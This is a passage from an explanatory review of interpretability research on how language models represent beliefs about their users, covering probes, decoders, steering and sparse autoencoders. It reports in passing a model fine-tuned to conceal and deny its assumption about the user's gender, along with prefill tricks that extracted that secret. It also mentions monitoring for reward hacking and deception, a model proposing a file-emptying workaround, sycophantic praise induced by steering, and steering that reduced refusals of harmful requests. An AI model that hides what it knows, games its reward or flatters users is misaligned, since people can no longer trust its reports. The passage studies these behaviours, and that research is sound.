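If the decoder had only learned to guess people's genders, we wouldn't expect it to match Llama's beliefs more often than the people's actual genders. But a default shared by Llama and the decoder could also produce this gap. If the biographies and obituaries made 70% of users men, a decoder that always answered "male" would match 70% of the revealed beliefs. It would be right about only half the participants if their genders were as evenly divided as in PRISM as a whole, where Neplenbroek and colleagues found that no gender accounts for more than about half. Choi and colleagues chose the two requests because they were not heavily biased, so such an extreme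 case is unlikely, though a milder lean would account for part of the difference. The comparison with the linear probe is also slightly uneven, because the probe saw only the five tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn, while the decoder saw the user's whole last message.

With the 70B model, the decoder was right about participants' gender 47% of the time. Asking the model directly gave the right answer 26% of the time with an open question and 6% with multiple choice. Guessing between men and women would score far more than 6%, so the model must usually have avoided committing itself, perhaps by declining to answer or choosing an uncommon option. Choi and colleagues suggest that asking may become less reliable as models grow more capable. The larger model may also have had more training not to guess people's gender, which would equally make its stated answer a poor guide to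 what it assumes.

### Steering needed every layer

To alter a belief, Choi and colleagues change Llama's activations while keeping the decoder's weights fixed. For example, to change Llama's belief about a user's location from Switzerland to Lebanon, they prepare ten questions whose correct answers would fit a user from Lebanon. They then adjust the activations in 20 small steps, each in the direction that makes the decoder more likely to give those answers. Finally, they put the changed activations back into Llama and examine its replies.

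The layer-15 decoder read user attributes about as well as the decoder that used every layer, but it was much worse for steering. Steering with either decoder soon switched that decoder's output to the target, but Llama's replies followed reliably only with the all-layer version. With the layer-15 version, the decoder's output changed to a new gender or country while Llama's replies stayed largely the same.

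A likely reason is that many small changes at layer 15 can produce the desired decoder output without altering anything that Llama's later layers use. The all-layer method can also intervene in many more places in the model, which is an advantage unrelated to what it has found. But access to every layer was not enough for good steering. Another decoder read the keys and values at each layer, which are the vectors that attention uses to find and fetch information from earlier tokens. It read about as well as the others but steered poorly. A decoder trained on Pan and colleagues' more general data was almost perfect at reading traits from users' descriptions of themselves, but it was also worse at steering. Both results support Baker and colleagues' warning about decoding.

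In a further experiment, the researchers changed Llama without using the decoder. They traced which neurons most influenced the country that Llama filled in on a user's biography, and found 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. They then turned up the France neurons while Llama read messages such as one about starting the day with kimchi jjigae, a Korean stew. The more they turned them up, the more likely Llama was to write "France". The answers of both the layer-15 and the all-layer decoder followed this change fairly closely, although neither had trained on edits of this kind. Because the user's words stayed the same, a decoder that relied only on them would have missed the change.

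### Belief Self-Distillation

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked the model directly for its beliefs about the user. They preferred multiple-choice questions because a model answering an open question may hedge, refuse or give an answer outside the list, leaving no clear probabilities to learn from. Five of their 13 attributes are demographic (gender, continent, education, income and political orientation), and the other eight concern the user's manner and purposes, such as emotional state, trust in AI and whether the user means harm. They asked each question in at least four versions, varying the wording and the order of the options, and averaged the answers to get b, a probability for each value of the attribute.

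The method uses two copies of the same model and leaves the weights of both fixed. The teacher reads a conversation but no question about the user. The student reads the question but not the conversation. A vector of 128 numbers connects them:

v = A h_T

h′_S = h_S + B v

Here h_T is the teacher's residual stream at one layer, a vector of 4,096 numbers taken at the last token of the conversation. The read map A compresses h_T into the user vector v. The write map B expands v, and the researchers add the result to the student's residual stream h_S at the same layer. The columns of B are perpendicular to one another and have length one, so applying B to v does not change its length.

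Training adjusts only A and B. It minimises the average over conversations and attributes of

D(b ‖ b̂) = Σₖ bₖ log(bₖ / b̂ₖ)

where bₖ is the probability that the model gives to option k with the conversation in view, and b̂ₖ is the probability that the student gives to it with only the vector to go on. D is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. Since the student never sees the conversation, anything it gets right about a particular user has to come through v.

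Holmov and colleagues trained on about 50,000 conversations from real chats and adversarial prompts, and repeated the work on three models of similar size. For Llama-3.1-8B, linear probes on v recovered the model's elicited beliefs with a macro F1 of 0.67 on new conversations. Probes on the full residual stream reached 0.70, and probes on random vectors reached 0.32. So v keeps most of the information that a linear probe can find in the full residual stream, with one thirty-second as many dimensions.

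To steer the model, the researchers average v over conversations in which the model takes the user to be a man, do the same for a woman, and add the difference between the two averages to the model's activations through B. They then ask the multiple-choice questions again and measure the *flip rate*, the proportion of answers that switch. They do this for 86 pairs of values and compare the results with steering computed from the raw activations and with a push of equal size in a random direction.

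| Model | User vector | Raw activations | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The user vector's advantage over raw activations is large in Llama, but the comparison favours the user vector because training selected B for its ability to change answers to these very questions, while the raw directions were untrained. When Holmov and colleagues kept v and replaced B with a random map, steering worked less well for 85 of the 86 pairs in Llama, which confirms that B had learned where to write. Flip rates can't distinguish whether B learned where to write a belief about the user or only where to write to influence answers about the user. Evidence from other behaviour is more informative. In the researchers' examples, writing to the user vector changed the protagonist of a story and the film that a model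 recommended, and editing the inferred intent made Llama refuse fewer harmful requests.

Steering also changed the model's beliefs about attributes it wasn't meant to affect. In Llama, the 12 untargeted attributes flipped 37% of the time on average, nearly half as often as the targeted one. Some of these changes would be expected from a model with a coherent picture of its user. If it comes to think the user is poor, it should probably also revise its guess about their education. But if changing the user's perceived gender also changes their perceived trust in AI, either the model holds a stereotype or the steering direction isn't specific to gender. The average doesn't separate these cases. That would require checking whether the unintended changes follow the associations among the model's beliefs in ordinary conversations.

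### Stated cues against natural conversation

Researchers often simulate a user by stating the user's trait in the prompt. Holmov and colleagues tested how this affects probes, using the approach of *Reading Between the Prompts* as their example. They put a sentence such as "I don't have much money" before an unrelated task, like explaining why people must file tax returns, and trained probes on the resulting activations. The probes for Llama scored a macro F1 of 0.99 on similar examples but 0.43 on natural conversations, where chance is 0.34. Qwen and OLMo showed almost the same drop. Probes trained on beliefs that Llama formed in natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on prompts that stated the trait.

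The researchers conclude that stating a trait may create a different representation from the one that forms naturally. Their data also support a simpler explanation. Each value had only four phrasings, and the researchers split training and test examples by task, not by phrasing. A probe could therefore score 0.99 by recognising those phrasings, and would then fail on any text without them. Withholding one phrasing of each value from training would have tested this. The two tests also differed in what counted as correct, which was the stated trait in one and the model's elicited belief in the other.

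Whichever explanation is right, a near-perfect score on stated traits is almost no evidence of how well a probe will work when users don't state their traits. The role-played conversations of Chen and colleagues are an intermediate case, since their invented users reveal traits over several messages but give more cues than most people do.

### The default user

In all three models, the user vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as their average, with a cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.92 (1 would mean exactly the same direction). About 80% of a typical vector, the square of the similarity, lies along the average, and only the remaining 20% or so distinguishes one user from another. Holmov and colleagues call the average the default user. Their probes classified it as a middle-income man from Europe who was apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign. Only the "benign" classification was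 confident, at 0.98, even though more than half of the data consisted of adversarial prompts.

They caution that the default probably reflects the conversations they used. It also depends on the method. Llama's default user was a man according to the user vector, but when Choi and colleagues asked Llama models for a story about the user, the models nearly always wrote about a woman. Choi and colleagues also mention the United States as a typical default country, rather than anywhere in Europe. These differences would make sense if the model has no firm representation of an unknown user and each method adds its own bias. The differences make it risky to treat any one default as the model's own representation of the user.

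Apart from their defaults, the three models represented differences between users in partly similar ways. A standard measure of similarity between sets of vectors, which runs from 0 to 1 and ignores the average, gave 0.73 to 0.79 for each pair of models, compared with 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the users. They also rotated one model's vectors to fit another's and tested them on conversations where the two models' beliefs differed. The transferred vector carried over the first model's belief 53 to 54% of the time, compared with 30% for a random rotation. These results modestly support the idea that different networks arrive at similar concepts of people. However, all three models processed the same conversations, and training shaped their vectors around the same 13 questions. Two systems that tracked only topic and tone would also show some agreement, and a comparison with word-count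 vectors would indicate how much.

### Is a text baseline still a fair objection?

Garg's baseline compares a probe for a trait with a classifier that only counts words. When the label is the model's own belief, a high baseline can show that the model forms its beliefs crudely, not that it has none. Suppose Llama assumed that every user who mentioned a dress was a woman. A word counter could predict that belief perfectly, but the belief would still affect which outfits Llama recommended and which pronouns it used.

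The objection still applies to claims about the decoder. A decoder might use the activations to reconstruct roughly what the user wrote, then draw its own conclusion. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, call this problem text inversion. It is a particular problem for Choi and colleagues because their decoder began as a copy of Llama. Given the same words, it would tend to make the same assumptions as Llama, so it could match Llama's revealed beliefs without reading them from the activations.

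There is good evidence that decoders can work this way. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder on the LatentQA data and tested it on facts such as the currency of a country named in the text. The decoder was right 64% of the time on average, and so was the same Llama model when given the text and no activations. The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations, and answers based on the reconstruction were about as good as the decoder's on most of the six tasks.

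Li and colleagues next taught a Llama model the biographies of invented people, without teaching them to the decoder. The decoder identified a person's country 72% of the time when their traits fitted the stereotype of their name, but only 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the traits among the names. After the shuffle, its answers matched the original stereotypes better than what the Llama model had learned. Part of the failure may lie in the activations, which need not encode every fact the model has learned about a person when it reads their name. But the decoder still answered with its own guesses, so it would be most misleading when the model has made an unexpected assumption about a user.

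Asking Llama directly is already a kind of text baseline, because the same network reads the whole conversation and answers. The decoder beat it on gender in PRISM, 61% to 56%. But Llama's training may make it less likely to name a user's gender, while the decoder's training rewards an answer. A fairer baseline would be a second copy of Llama, fine-tuned on the same SynthSys questions but given the text instead of the activations. If it also matched revealed beliefs 73% of the time, the activations would have added nothing. The neuron experiment partly addresses this concern, because the decoder's answers followed a change in Llama that was not in the transcript. But the experiment covers only three countries and users whose messages made their nationality easy to guess.

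A decoder that reads activations can also, in principle, outperform a model that reads the text. Bauer and colleagues tested a decoder on why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the final token's activations and 2.10 when given those of the last 50 tokens, which was better than the same model did when it read the full text. To discourage text inversion, they also had a language model split pieces of reasoning in two and write training questions about the second half that the text of the first half would not easily answer. The equivalent for user models would be questions about how the chatbot will treat a user in its next reply, chosen so that another capable reader of the conversation would often predict wrongly.

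### Do these beliefs exist before anyone asks?

Asking a model a question may create the belief that its answer seems to reveal. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that a follow-up question lets a model make further inferences from the whole conversation, combining cues that it had not combined earlier. For example, to answer a question about driving licences, the chatbot needs to know the user's country. It might infer Japan only at that point, having previously represented only that the user had mentioned Shibuya.

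The answers to direct questions show some of this instability. Across the attributes Holmov and colleagues tested, different versions of a question gave the majority answer 72 to 78% of the time on average. That is not far above the 69% expected from coin tosses for a question with two options and four versions. Agreement was much higher for the user's intent, at 92 to 95%. The models may have had a settled answer for some attributes and made one up on the spot for others. Holmov and colleagues acknowledge that beliefs may depend on how one elicits them, and that a fixed list of questions shapes what the user vector contains.

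Belief Self-Distillation shows that the information behind the student's answer was present before any question was asked. The researchers take the teacher's activations before it has seen a question, and the student answers from those activations alone. But that information may have been evidence rather than a conclusion, and the student would give the right answer in either case. For example, the activations could record that a user wrote about overdue rent, and the student could infer a low income only once the question mentioned income.

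*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for personal AI agents, which store information about a user between sessions. It separates the user model an agent retains from the state the agent assembles for a particular request, so the same retained information can produce different states for different requests. A chatbot may do the same within one conversation, carrying a lot of evidence about the user from message to message and using it to form a belief about their income or country when a request makes that relevant.

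If so, the useful question is whether the beliefs behind different replies agree. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) sets out a way to test this. Take a statement that is either true or false, such as "the user is a woman", and suppose that each conversation x gives the model a single degree of belief z(x) between 0 and 1. The test is whether that one number predicts the model's responses under many different instructions c. In simplified form,

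P(response | x, c) = f_c(z(x))

where each instruction has its own function f_c, which must behave like a sensible preference: one response suits the statement being true and another suits it being false. If z has to change with the instruction, there is no single belief behind the answers.

This form allows a question to have its own bias. Llama might write mostly about women when asked for a story and still have a belief about the user's gender, as long as the users it treats as women in a biography are more likely than others to be women in the story. Choi and colleagues discarded the story request because of its bias. With enough sampled stories, they could have used it to check whether the same belief produces different replies.

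The best evidence that a model makes assumptions about its user without being asked to comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic. In their method, one copy of a language model writes a short description of a single activation vector, and another copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, without specifying which traits to look for. The researchers applied the method to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the descriptions portrayed the user as a native Russian speaker before the user mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They later found faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language, which would have taught the model to look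 for signs of a user's native language.

The descriptions were not answers to a question, so the references to Russian could not have been guessed from one. The descriptions contain many false details, but their general themes are more reliable, as are claims that recur across tokens, such as the references to Russian. It is less certain what these references show about the user. In this and four similar transcripts, the researchers counted mentions of the language the model would later use, and a plan to reply in Russian would produce such mentions as readily as a belief that the user was Russian.

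## Features about users found by dictionary learning

Dictionary learning starts without labels, so it could reveal a distinction between users that nobody had thought to test. A linear probe, by contrast, can find only the trait that a researcher trained it on, and Holmov and colleagues could find only the 13 kinds of belief they asked about. *Position* (2025) argues that discovering unknown concepts is the best use of dictionary learning. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) remarks that the method would have avoided the mistaken assumption that Othello-GPT sorts discs into black and white.

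### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers, one for each feature *i*:

fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or active to some degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild x by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each multiplied by how active the feature is:

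x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Training adjusts the weights w and d and the constants b and c to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the features and is weighted by λ.

Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers and the autoencoder had three features, with unit-length directions (1, 0) for women, (0, 1) for clothing and (0.6, 0.8) for women's clothing. Let λ be 1 and c be 0, and let the word "dress" produce the vector (3, 4). The autoencoder can rebuild this vector exactly by setting the first feature to 3 and the second to 4, for a loss of 7, or by setting the third feature to 5 and the others to 0, for a loss of 5. Lowering the third feature to 4.5 reduces the loss further. The rebuilt vector is then (2.7, 3.6), which adds an error of 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25, but the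 penalty falls to 4.5 and the total to 4.75.

The example also shows a weakness of dictionary learning. When two things often occur together, the method favors a single feature for the combination over one feature for each, because fewer features then need to be active. A message from a woman asking about dresses might activate a feature for women's clothing but none for women.

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

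To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most, and a person or another language model describes what the passages have in common. Templeton and colleagues checked some labels by having a stronger model rate how well about 1,000 activating passages fitted each one. Strongly activating passages fitted consistently, and weakly activating ones less so. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, was also weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks. This check tests whether the concept is present when the feature is active. The researchers found it harder to measure how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present. So a feature labeled "woman" could be active only for women and still be inactive for most of them.

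A feature's label describes what activates it, so researchers have to test its effects separately by steering. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Sonnet normally replied that the phrase was old. When researchers set a feature for sycophantic praise to five times its usual maximum, Sonnet called the user an unmatched genius.

### People in the text and the person typing

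Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet the line 'John says, "I want to be alone right now." John feels' and measured which features did the most to make "sad" more likely than "happy" as the next word. The top two were a feature for people who want to be alone and a feature for sadness that became active at "John feels". Features for the words "be" and "alone" were among the most active in the sentence but had less effect on the prediction. Since the line never mentions sadness, the network had inferred something about John's state of mind and used it to predict the next word.

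A chatbot would need to make the same kind of inference about its user. But the sadness feature also responds to people other than John. The passages that activate it most include one about a sad child and one about a woman who has just lost her husband. A network could represent that its user is sad in two ways. It might have a dedicated feature for sad users, which would stay off when a user describes a sad friend. Or it might have only the general feature and activate it at the tokens where users refer to themselves, so that later layers could read it from those tokens. A dictionary would reveal a dedicated feature directly. If there is only the general feature, a researcher would also have to look at where it is active.

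Nearly all the features that Templeton and colleagues describe are general, such as features for sadness, countries, or famous people like Einstein. One feature responds to writers referring to themselves with words like "I" and "me", but it does so for any writer. They also found a feature that seems to help represent the assistant's role. When they set its activation to minus two times its maximum, Sonnet answered "Who are you?" by calling itself a person. They report no similar feature for the user. A likely reason is that they trained the dictionaries on text without any chats in the format Sonnet uses, so the dictionaries had little data from which to learn what distinguishes a chatbot's user from other people.

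Two years later, Anthropic was routinely using features to check new models, but mostly for signs of the model's own misconduct. For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview, the company used features to monitor training transcripts for reward hacking, deception, distress and awareness of being tested. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the card, describes a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" that was active when the model proposed emptying some files as a workaround for deleting them. A label such as "distress" doesn't specify whose distress it is, so someone would have to check whether the feature responds to the model's situation, the user's, or both.

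Researchers have published few features that are specific to a chatbot's user. The networks may contain more that researchers haven't looked for.

A newer kind of dictionary may make the search easier. An ordinary autoencoder gives a separate set of active features for every token, many of them concerned with syntax or individual words. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, trained one on the average of the residual stream over a whole turn of n tokens:

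x̄ = (1/n) Σₜ xₜ

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes a method that averages over each turn of a conversation, so a 500-token message from a user has one set of features instead of 500. According to the paper, averaging should smooth away what varies from token to token and keep what persists, such as topic. In tests on real chats with the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model judge preferred the averaged features to ordinary ones 77% of the time as a full description of a turn. The averaged features were less useful for picking one turn out of ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for ordinary features, which often capture particular phrases.

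A user's age or education should persist through a message, and Soni and colleagues found that averages over tokens predicted a writer's traits better than the last token did. But if a message is about the user's father, the average also includes the father's traits. If networks represent users with general features at particular tokens, averaging discards the information about who each feature describes.

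### A model that hides its user's gender

To test whether dictionaries can reveal what a model assumes about its user, researchers need a model whose assumption they already know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) made two such models by fine-tuning copies of Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight chatbot from Google. They trained one copy on 500 first-person questions with answers that suited a woman, and the other with answers that suited a man. For example, when a user asked how much iron someone with their characteristics needs, the training answer was 18 mg a day for the first copy and 8 mg for the second. Further examples taught both copies to deny knowing the user's gender. The researchers also mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat, because training on a narrow set of examples can leave a trace in the activations that is unrealistically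 easy to find.

In this experiment, both copies answer questions that don't reveal the user's gender, such as "How can I improve my posture while I work at a desk?" The information about gender comes from the weights. A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, acted as an auditor and guessed whether the chatbot was treating its user as male or female. It was right about half the time when it saw only the conversation, which is no better than chance.

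The researchers then recorded the activations at the first-person pronouns in the user's message and passed them through a public sparse autoencoder. They ranked the features by

score = (average activation) × log(1 / d)

where d is the share of all tokens on which the feature is active. The second factor favours rare features. One that is active on a thousandth of tokens gets about ten times the weight of one that is active on half of them. The auditor read the descriptions of the top 200 features, kept those that explicitly concerned gender, such as features for pronouns, names and titles, and made its guess. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) later used very similar criteria in its own gender test.

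| What the auditor received | Ordinary questions | Direct questions about gender |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 52% | 50% |
| Also words from the logit lens | 68% | 66% |
| Also words closest to the active features | 58% | 61% |
| Also descriptions of the active features | 85% | 87% |
| Also a reply whose opening the auditor's side had written | – | 95% |
| Also a message the chatbot wrote as the user | – | 98% |

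The logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into the words that the model would predict from them. Cywiński and colleagues write that such words generally helped their auditors more than feature descriptions did, but for gender the descriptions did much better. The descriptions' lead may come partly from the filtering step, which the logit lens words did not go through. When the researchers took the descriptions from the original Gemma instead, the auditor's accuracy on ordinary questions fell to 50%, so the signal came from the fine-tuning.

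The two most accurate methods didn't use activations. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the chatbot's reply, "Alright, I'll say your gender now and nothing else", followed by a few words leading up to the answer, and let the chatbot finish. Accuracy depended heavily on the exact wording, ranging from 45 to 88% across ten such openings in preliminary tests. In the other method, the researchers had the chatbot write the user's next message, where its training to keep the secret apparently didn't apply.

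The gender features were active at "I" and "my" even in ordinary questions, such as one about posture, which suggests that a model's beliefs about its user can exist before anyone asks about them. However, each copy had learned a single gender for all its users, so neither had to infer anything from a conversation.

The autoencoder was also trained on Gemma before the fine-tuning, so it cannot have learned a feature for these models' secret. The auditor must have succeeded because general features for women or men became active at words referring to the user. This suggests that a network can represent something about its user without a dedicated feature. Cywiński and colleagues also found that the fine-tuned model often confused first-person pronouns with others, and they added 75 training examples in which a user asks about the chatbot's own gender and the chatbot replies that it has none.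 The first round of training had evidently not tied the gender firmly to the user. One could test how firmly the final version does so by comparing the same features at "my" and at "my brother's".

The experiment doesn't test the main advantage of dictionary learning, because the auditor was already looking for gender and had only two answers to choose from. An investigator who didn't know to look for gender would have 200 feature descriptions and no way to tell which mattered.

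### Predictive Concept Decoders

An ordinary autoencoder keeps whatever helps to rebuild the activations, whether or not it affects anything the model writes. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, instead trained a dictionary to help predict text. Their encoder reads an activation vector a from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B and computes

a′ = E · TopK(W a + b)

W computes a score for each of 32,768 concepts. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and E turns those 16 back into a vector, a′. The decoder, a second copy of Llama, receives a′ in place of words.

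For training, the researchers cut web passages into three pieces of 16 tokens each. Llama reads the first two pieces, the encoder compresses Llama's activations on the second, and the decoder predicts the third from the compressed version. The encoder therefore learns to keep concepts that help with prediction. But the decoder learns to predict the passage's actual continuation rather than Llama's continuation, so a concept can help the decoder without playing any part in Llama's computation. When the researchers instead trained the decoder to match Llama's predictions, the results were slightly worse.

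Choi and colleagues then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about users from the SynthSys data, withholding gender and age for the test. Once the encoder had trained on 36 million tokens, the decoder answered these questions about as well as a LatentQA decoder, which reads the full residual stream. So 16 concepts per token were enough to capture Llama's assumptions about a user's gender and age, at least in conversations selected because the assumption was clear. They also compared their method with asking Llama directly, but only on other tasks, such as recognising that a prompt had tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions. On one type of trick, the decoder succeeded half the time and every other method less than 30% of the time.

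The decoder did poorly on user traits when Huang and colleagues replaced its encoder with an ordinary sparse autoencoder, but ordinary features may still contain the information. The researchers also tested the concepts on their own, partly by checking whether any single concept could separate users with different traits. With enough training data, ordinary autoencoders with 50 active features did better than the new encoder on these tests. The new encoder seems to be better for supplying a decoder, while an ordinary one may still be better for a person who wants to read the list of concepts.

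The sparse list lets a person inspect the concepts behind an answer. In one example, Llama's instructions described its user as having "male-pattern genetic predispositions", and the user asked about the warning signs of hormonal imbalances. The decoder received only activations from the user's message. Two of the relevant concepts had labels about the names "Jeff" and "Luis", although neither name appeared in the conversation. The labels alone aren't enough to determine what these concepts represent. The concepts may represent maleness, with labels that mention names because the web passages used for labelling happened to contain them. Or they may represent certain names and be weakly active for men in general.

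Labels can also make a concept seem more meaningful than it is. When Llama refused harmful requests, the decoder attributed about half of the refusals to worries about legal liability. Huang and colleagues found support for this in a concept about legal contexts and responsibility, which was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. But that concept's label starts with "tokens like '.'". A concept that responds to full stops could also be active on many harmless messages, so the 48 cases are weak evidence without a comparison with such messages.

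### What a dictionary can miss

The number of features in a dictionary affects which concepts it seems to contain. Templeton and colleagues found that a single feature for San Francisco in their smallest dictionary became two features in the next and eleven in the largest. A feature for women could similarly split into narrower ones, such as women asking about health and women at work, none of which would respond to every woman. The numerical example has the opposite problem, since its features combine concepts.

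Rare concepts may have no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept occurring once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with around a billion working features. Their largest had about 12 million, since most of its 34 million features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. Gender is common enough in text to get a feature easily, but users who only pretend to be doctors are much rarer. The model may still represent such users even if the dictionary has no feature for them.

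When a researcher already knows what to look for, it is unclear whether dictionaries have any advantage over probes. Templeton and colleagues built simple probes from the same few examples they had used to find features. They couldn't interpret the probes' directions, and steering with them usually failed where steering with features had worked. They note that this result applies only when there are very few examples. In a 2025 study of many classification tasks, Kantamneni, Engels and others reported that adding sparse autoencoder features to a set of ordinary probing methods did not consistently improve results, even when labelled examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. A probe is therefore the obvious first choice for age or gender, where labelled conversations are easy to produce.

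Some active features may have nothing to do with what the user means. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) added typing errors to ordinary text and counted the extra features that became active in the sixth layer of GPT-2. More unrelated concepts appeared as the share of words with errors increased. GPT-2 is small and old, and larger models may handle misspelt words better. If the effect persists in them, the list of features for a child or someone still learning English would contain more false entries than the list for a careful adult writer. A researcher comparing the two groups could then mistake the effects of bad spelling for differences in how the model represents the users.

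## Editing the user representation to see what the model does with it

A feature for women may be active at the word "my" in a user's request without affecting the model's answer. Researchers can test whether it has an effect by changing the representation, keeping the request the same and comparing the answers. Any systematic difference must then come from the edit. It is harder to tell whether the edit changed the model's representation of its user or only made certain words more or less likely.

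### Pushing towards a trait

Chen and colleagues ran this test in their 2024 study of Llama-2-Chat, using their probes to supply the steering directions. They replaced the residual stream vector x with

x′ = x + N θ/‖θ‖

where θ is the probe's weight vector for the target category, such as upper socioeconomic status, ‖θ‖ is its length, and N is again the strength of the push. The probe's own score rises from θ·x to θ·x + N‖θ‖, so a large enough N will always make the probe output the new trait. The reply need not follow, as Choi and colleagues found when they steered with their layer-15 decoder.

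For each of the four traits, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, and checked whether the edited model's answers suited the target. The success rate was between 0.93 and 1.00 with the control probes (at least 28 of the 30 questions), and between 0.80 and 0.93 with the reading probes. The gap is only a few questions per trait, but it makes sense because the reading probes come from a token where the model is about to name the trait, and a direction that helps the model write the word "female" doesn't necessarily affect what it recommends to women.

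In one example, a chatbot was asked about flights to Hawaii, and whether it offered a direct flight depended on which socioeconomic status the researchers had steered its representation of the user towards. Airline timetables are the same for rich and poor passengers, so the edit changed the information in the answer and not only its tone. A user whom the model took to be poor could miss a convenient flight without learning why.

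Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the test to several open-weight chatbots as a causal mediation analysis, which asks whether a cause works through a particular intermediate step. Here the cause is what the user writes, the intermediate step is the model's representation of the user, and the outcome is the answer. They used probes to measure how the user's text affects the representation. To measure how the representation affects the answer, they edited it and compared the answers to 120 requests. The edits had the same effects on the answers as putting the information about the user into the prompt. When the researchers gradually raised the represented socioeconomic status, the prices of the items the models suggested also rose in steps. This is hard to explain as mere disruption, which would be more likely to make the suggestions worse than more expensive.

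In the abstract, Chen and colleagues write that the analysis "suggests" a causal role. This caution is justified because a user's words may also affect the answer without passing through the representation. Measuring how much of the ordinary effect passes through it would require having the user write as a woman, holding the representation at the value it would have for a man, and checking how much of the difference in the answers disappears. The comparison with the prompt is also limited, because most users hint at their traits without stating them, and the probes that Holmov and colleagues trained on stated traits did badly on natural conversations.

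### Tracing the effect of a hint

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied changes in a model's answers caused by cues to a trait the user never stated, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, the slang phrase "no cap" or a question about playground games. They had GPT-4o write 50 sets of matched conversations, with five exchanges in each conversation. In the cued versions, every user message contained one cue to the user's race, gender or age. In the neutral version, fillers replaced the cues, and the topics of the assistant's turns stayed the same. Every conversation ended with the same request for five films.

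The researchers measured in two ways how much the recommendations changed. They compared the films' plot summaries, using one minus the cosine similarity of two text embeddings. They also had GPT-4o label which films were associated with the trait, and counted how many of the five were. A human annotator agreed with 80% of a sample of the labels, but with only 63% of those for age. Cues that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations in all five models, which had between 7 and 14 billion parameters. Cues that the user was White did not change the recommendations in any of the models.

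To find where in the network the cues took effect, Yan and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on the neutral conversation, but at one layer they replaced the vector at the last token with the vector from the cued conversation. They then computed

E = 1 − D(patched, cued) / (D(neutral, cued) + 0.005)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of next-token probabilities differ. The small constant prevents division by something close to zero. If copying the vector fully reproduces the cued prediction, E is 1. If it makes no difference, E is about 0. The researchers kept the ten layers with the highest average E for each model and trait.

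This procedure probably favours late layers, whatever they represent. The model predicts the next token using only the last layer's vector at the last token, so copying that vector reproduces the cued prediction exactly and E is 1. Layers shortly before the last will usually score high too, because their activations already hold a good deal of information about the next word, which in this experiment is normally the beginning of a film title. Some of what the patching located may therefore be the model's choice of film rather than its representation of the user, which it may have formed earlier or not at all.

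For each conversation the researchers then measured how far the cues had moved the activations in those layers:

s = ‖x_cued − x_neutral‖ / ‖x_request‖

The denominator comes from running the model on the request for films alone. Across the 50 conversations, s correlated with the change in the recommendations. The highest of the 80 correlations was 0.87, for Llama-3-8B and cues that the user was Asian. Across models and measures, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.85 for cues that the user was Black, and from 0.39 to 0.80 for cues that the user was a child. For cues that the user was White, which did not reliably change the recommendations, no correlation exceeded 0.34.

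So larger changes in the model's activations went with larger changes in its answers, at least for the cues that had a clear effect. But s measures only how far the activations moved, not where they moved to. A conversation full of distinctive subjects would probably shift both the activations and the choice of films more than a bland one would, even in a network that represented those subjects but not its user.

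### Two traits at once

A picture of a person should combine several traits. Yan and colleagues tested this with conversations in which two messages hinted at one trait and two at another. For comparison, they made versions that kept the cues to one trait and replaced the others with fillers. Let v₁ and v₂ be the changes in the activations that the two traits' cues cause separately, and v₁₂ the change they cause together. The researchers looked for the weights that gave the best fit to

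v₁₂ ≈ a v₁ + b v₂

For race and gender in Llama, the weights averaged 0.84 and 0.80, where two weights of 1 would mean exact addition. Across all models and pairs of traits, the average length of the error was between 30 and 42% of the length of v₁₂. Using v₁ or v₂ alone always gave a worse fit, so both traits' cues contributed to v₁₂.

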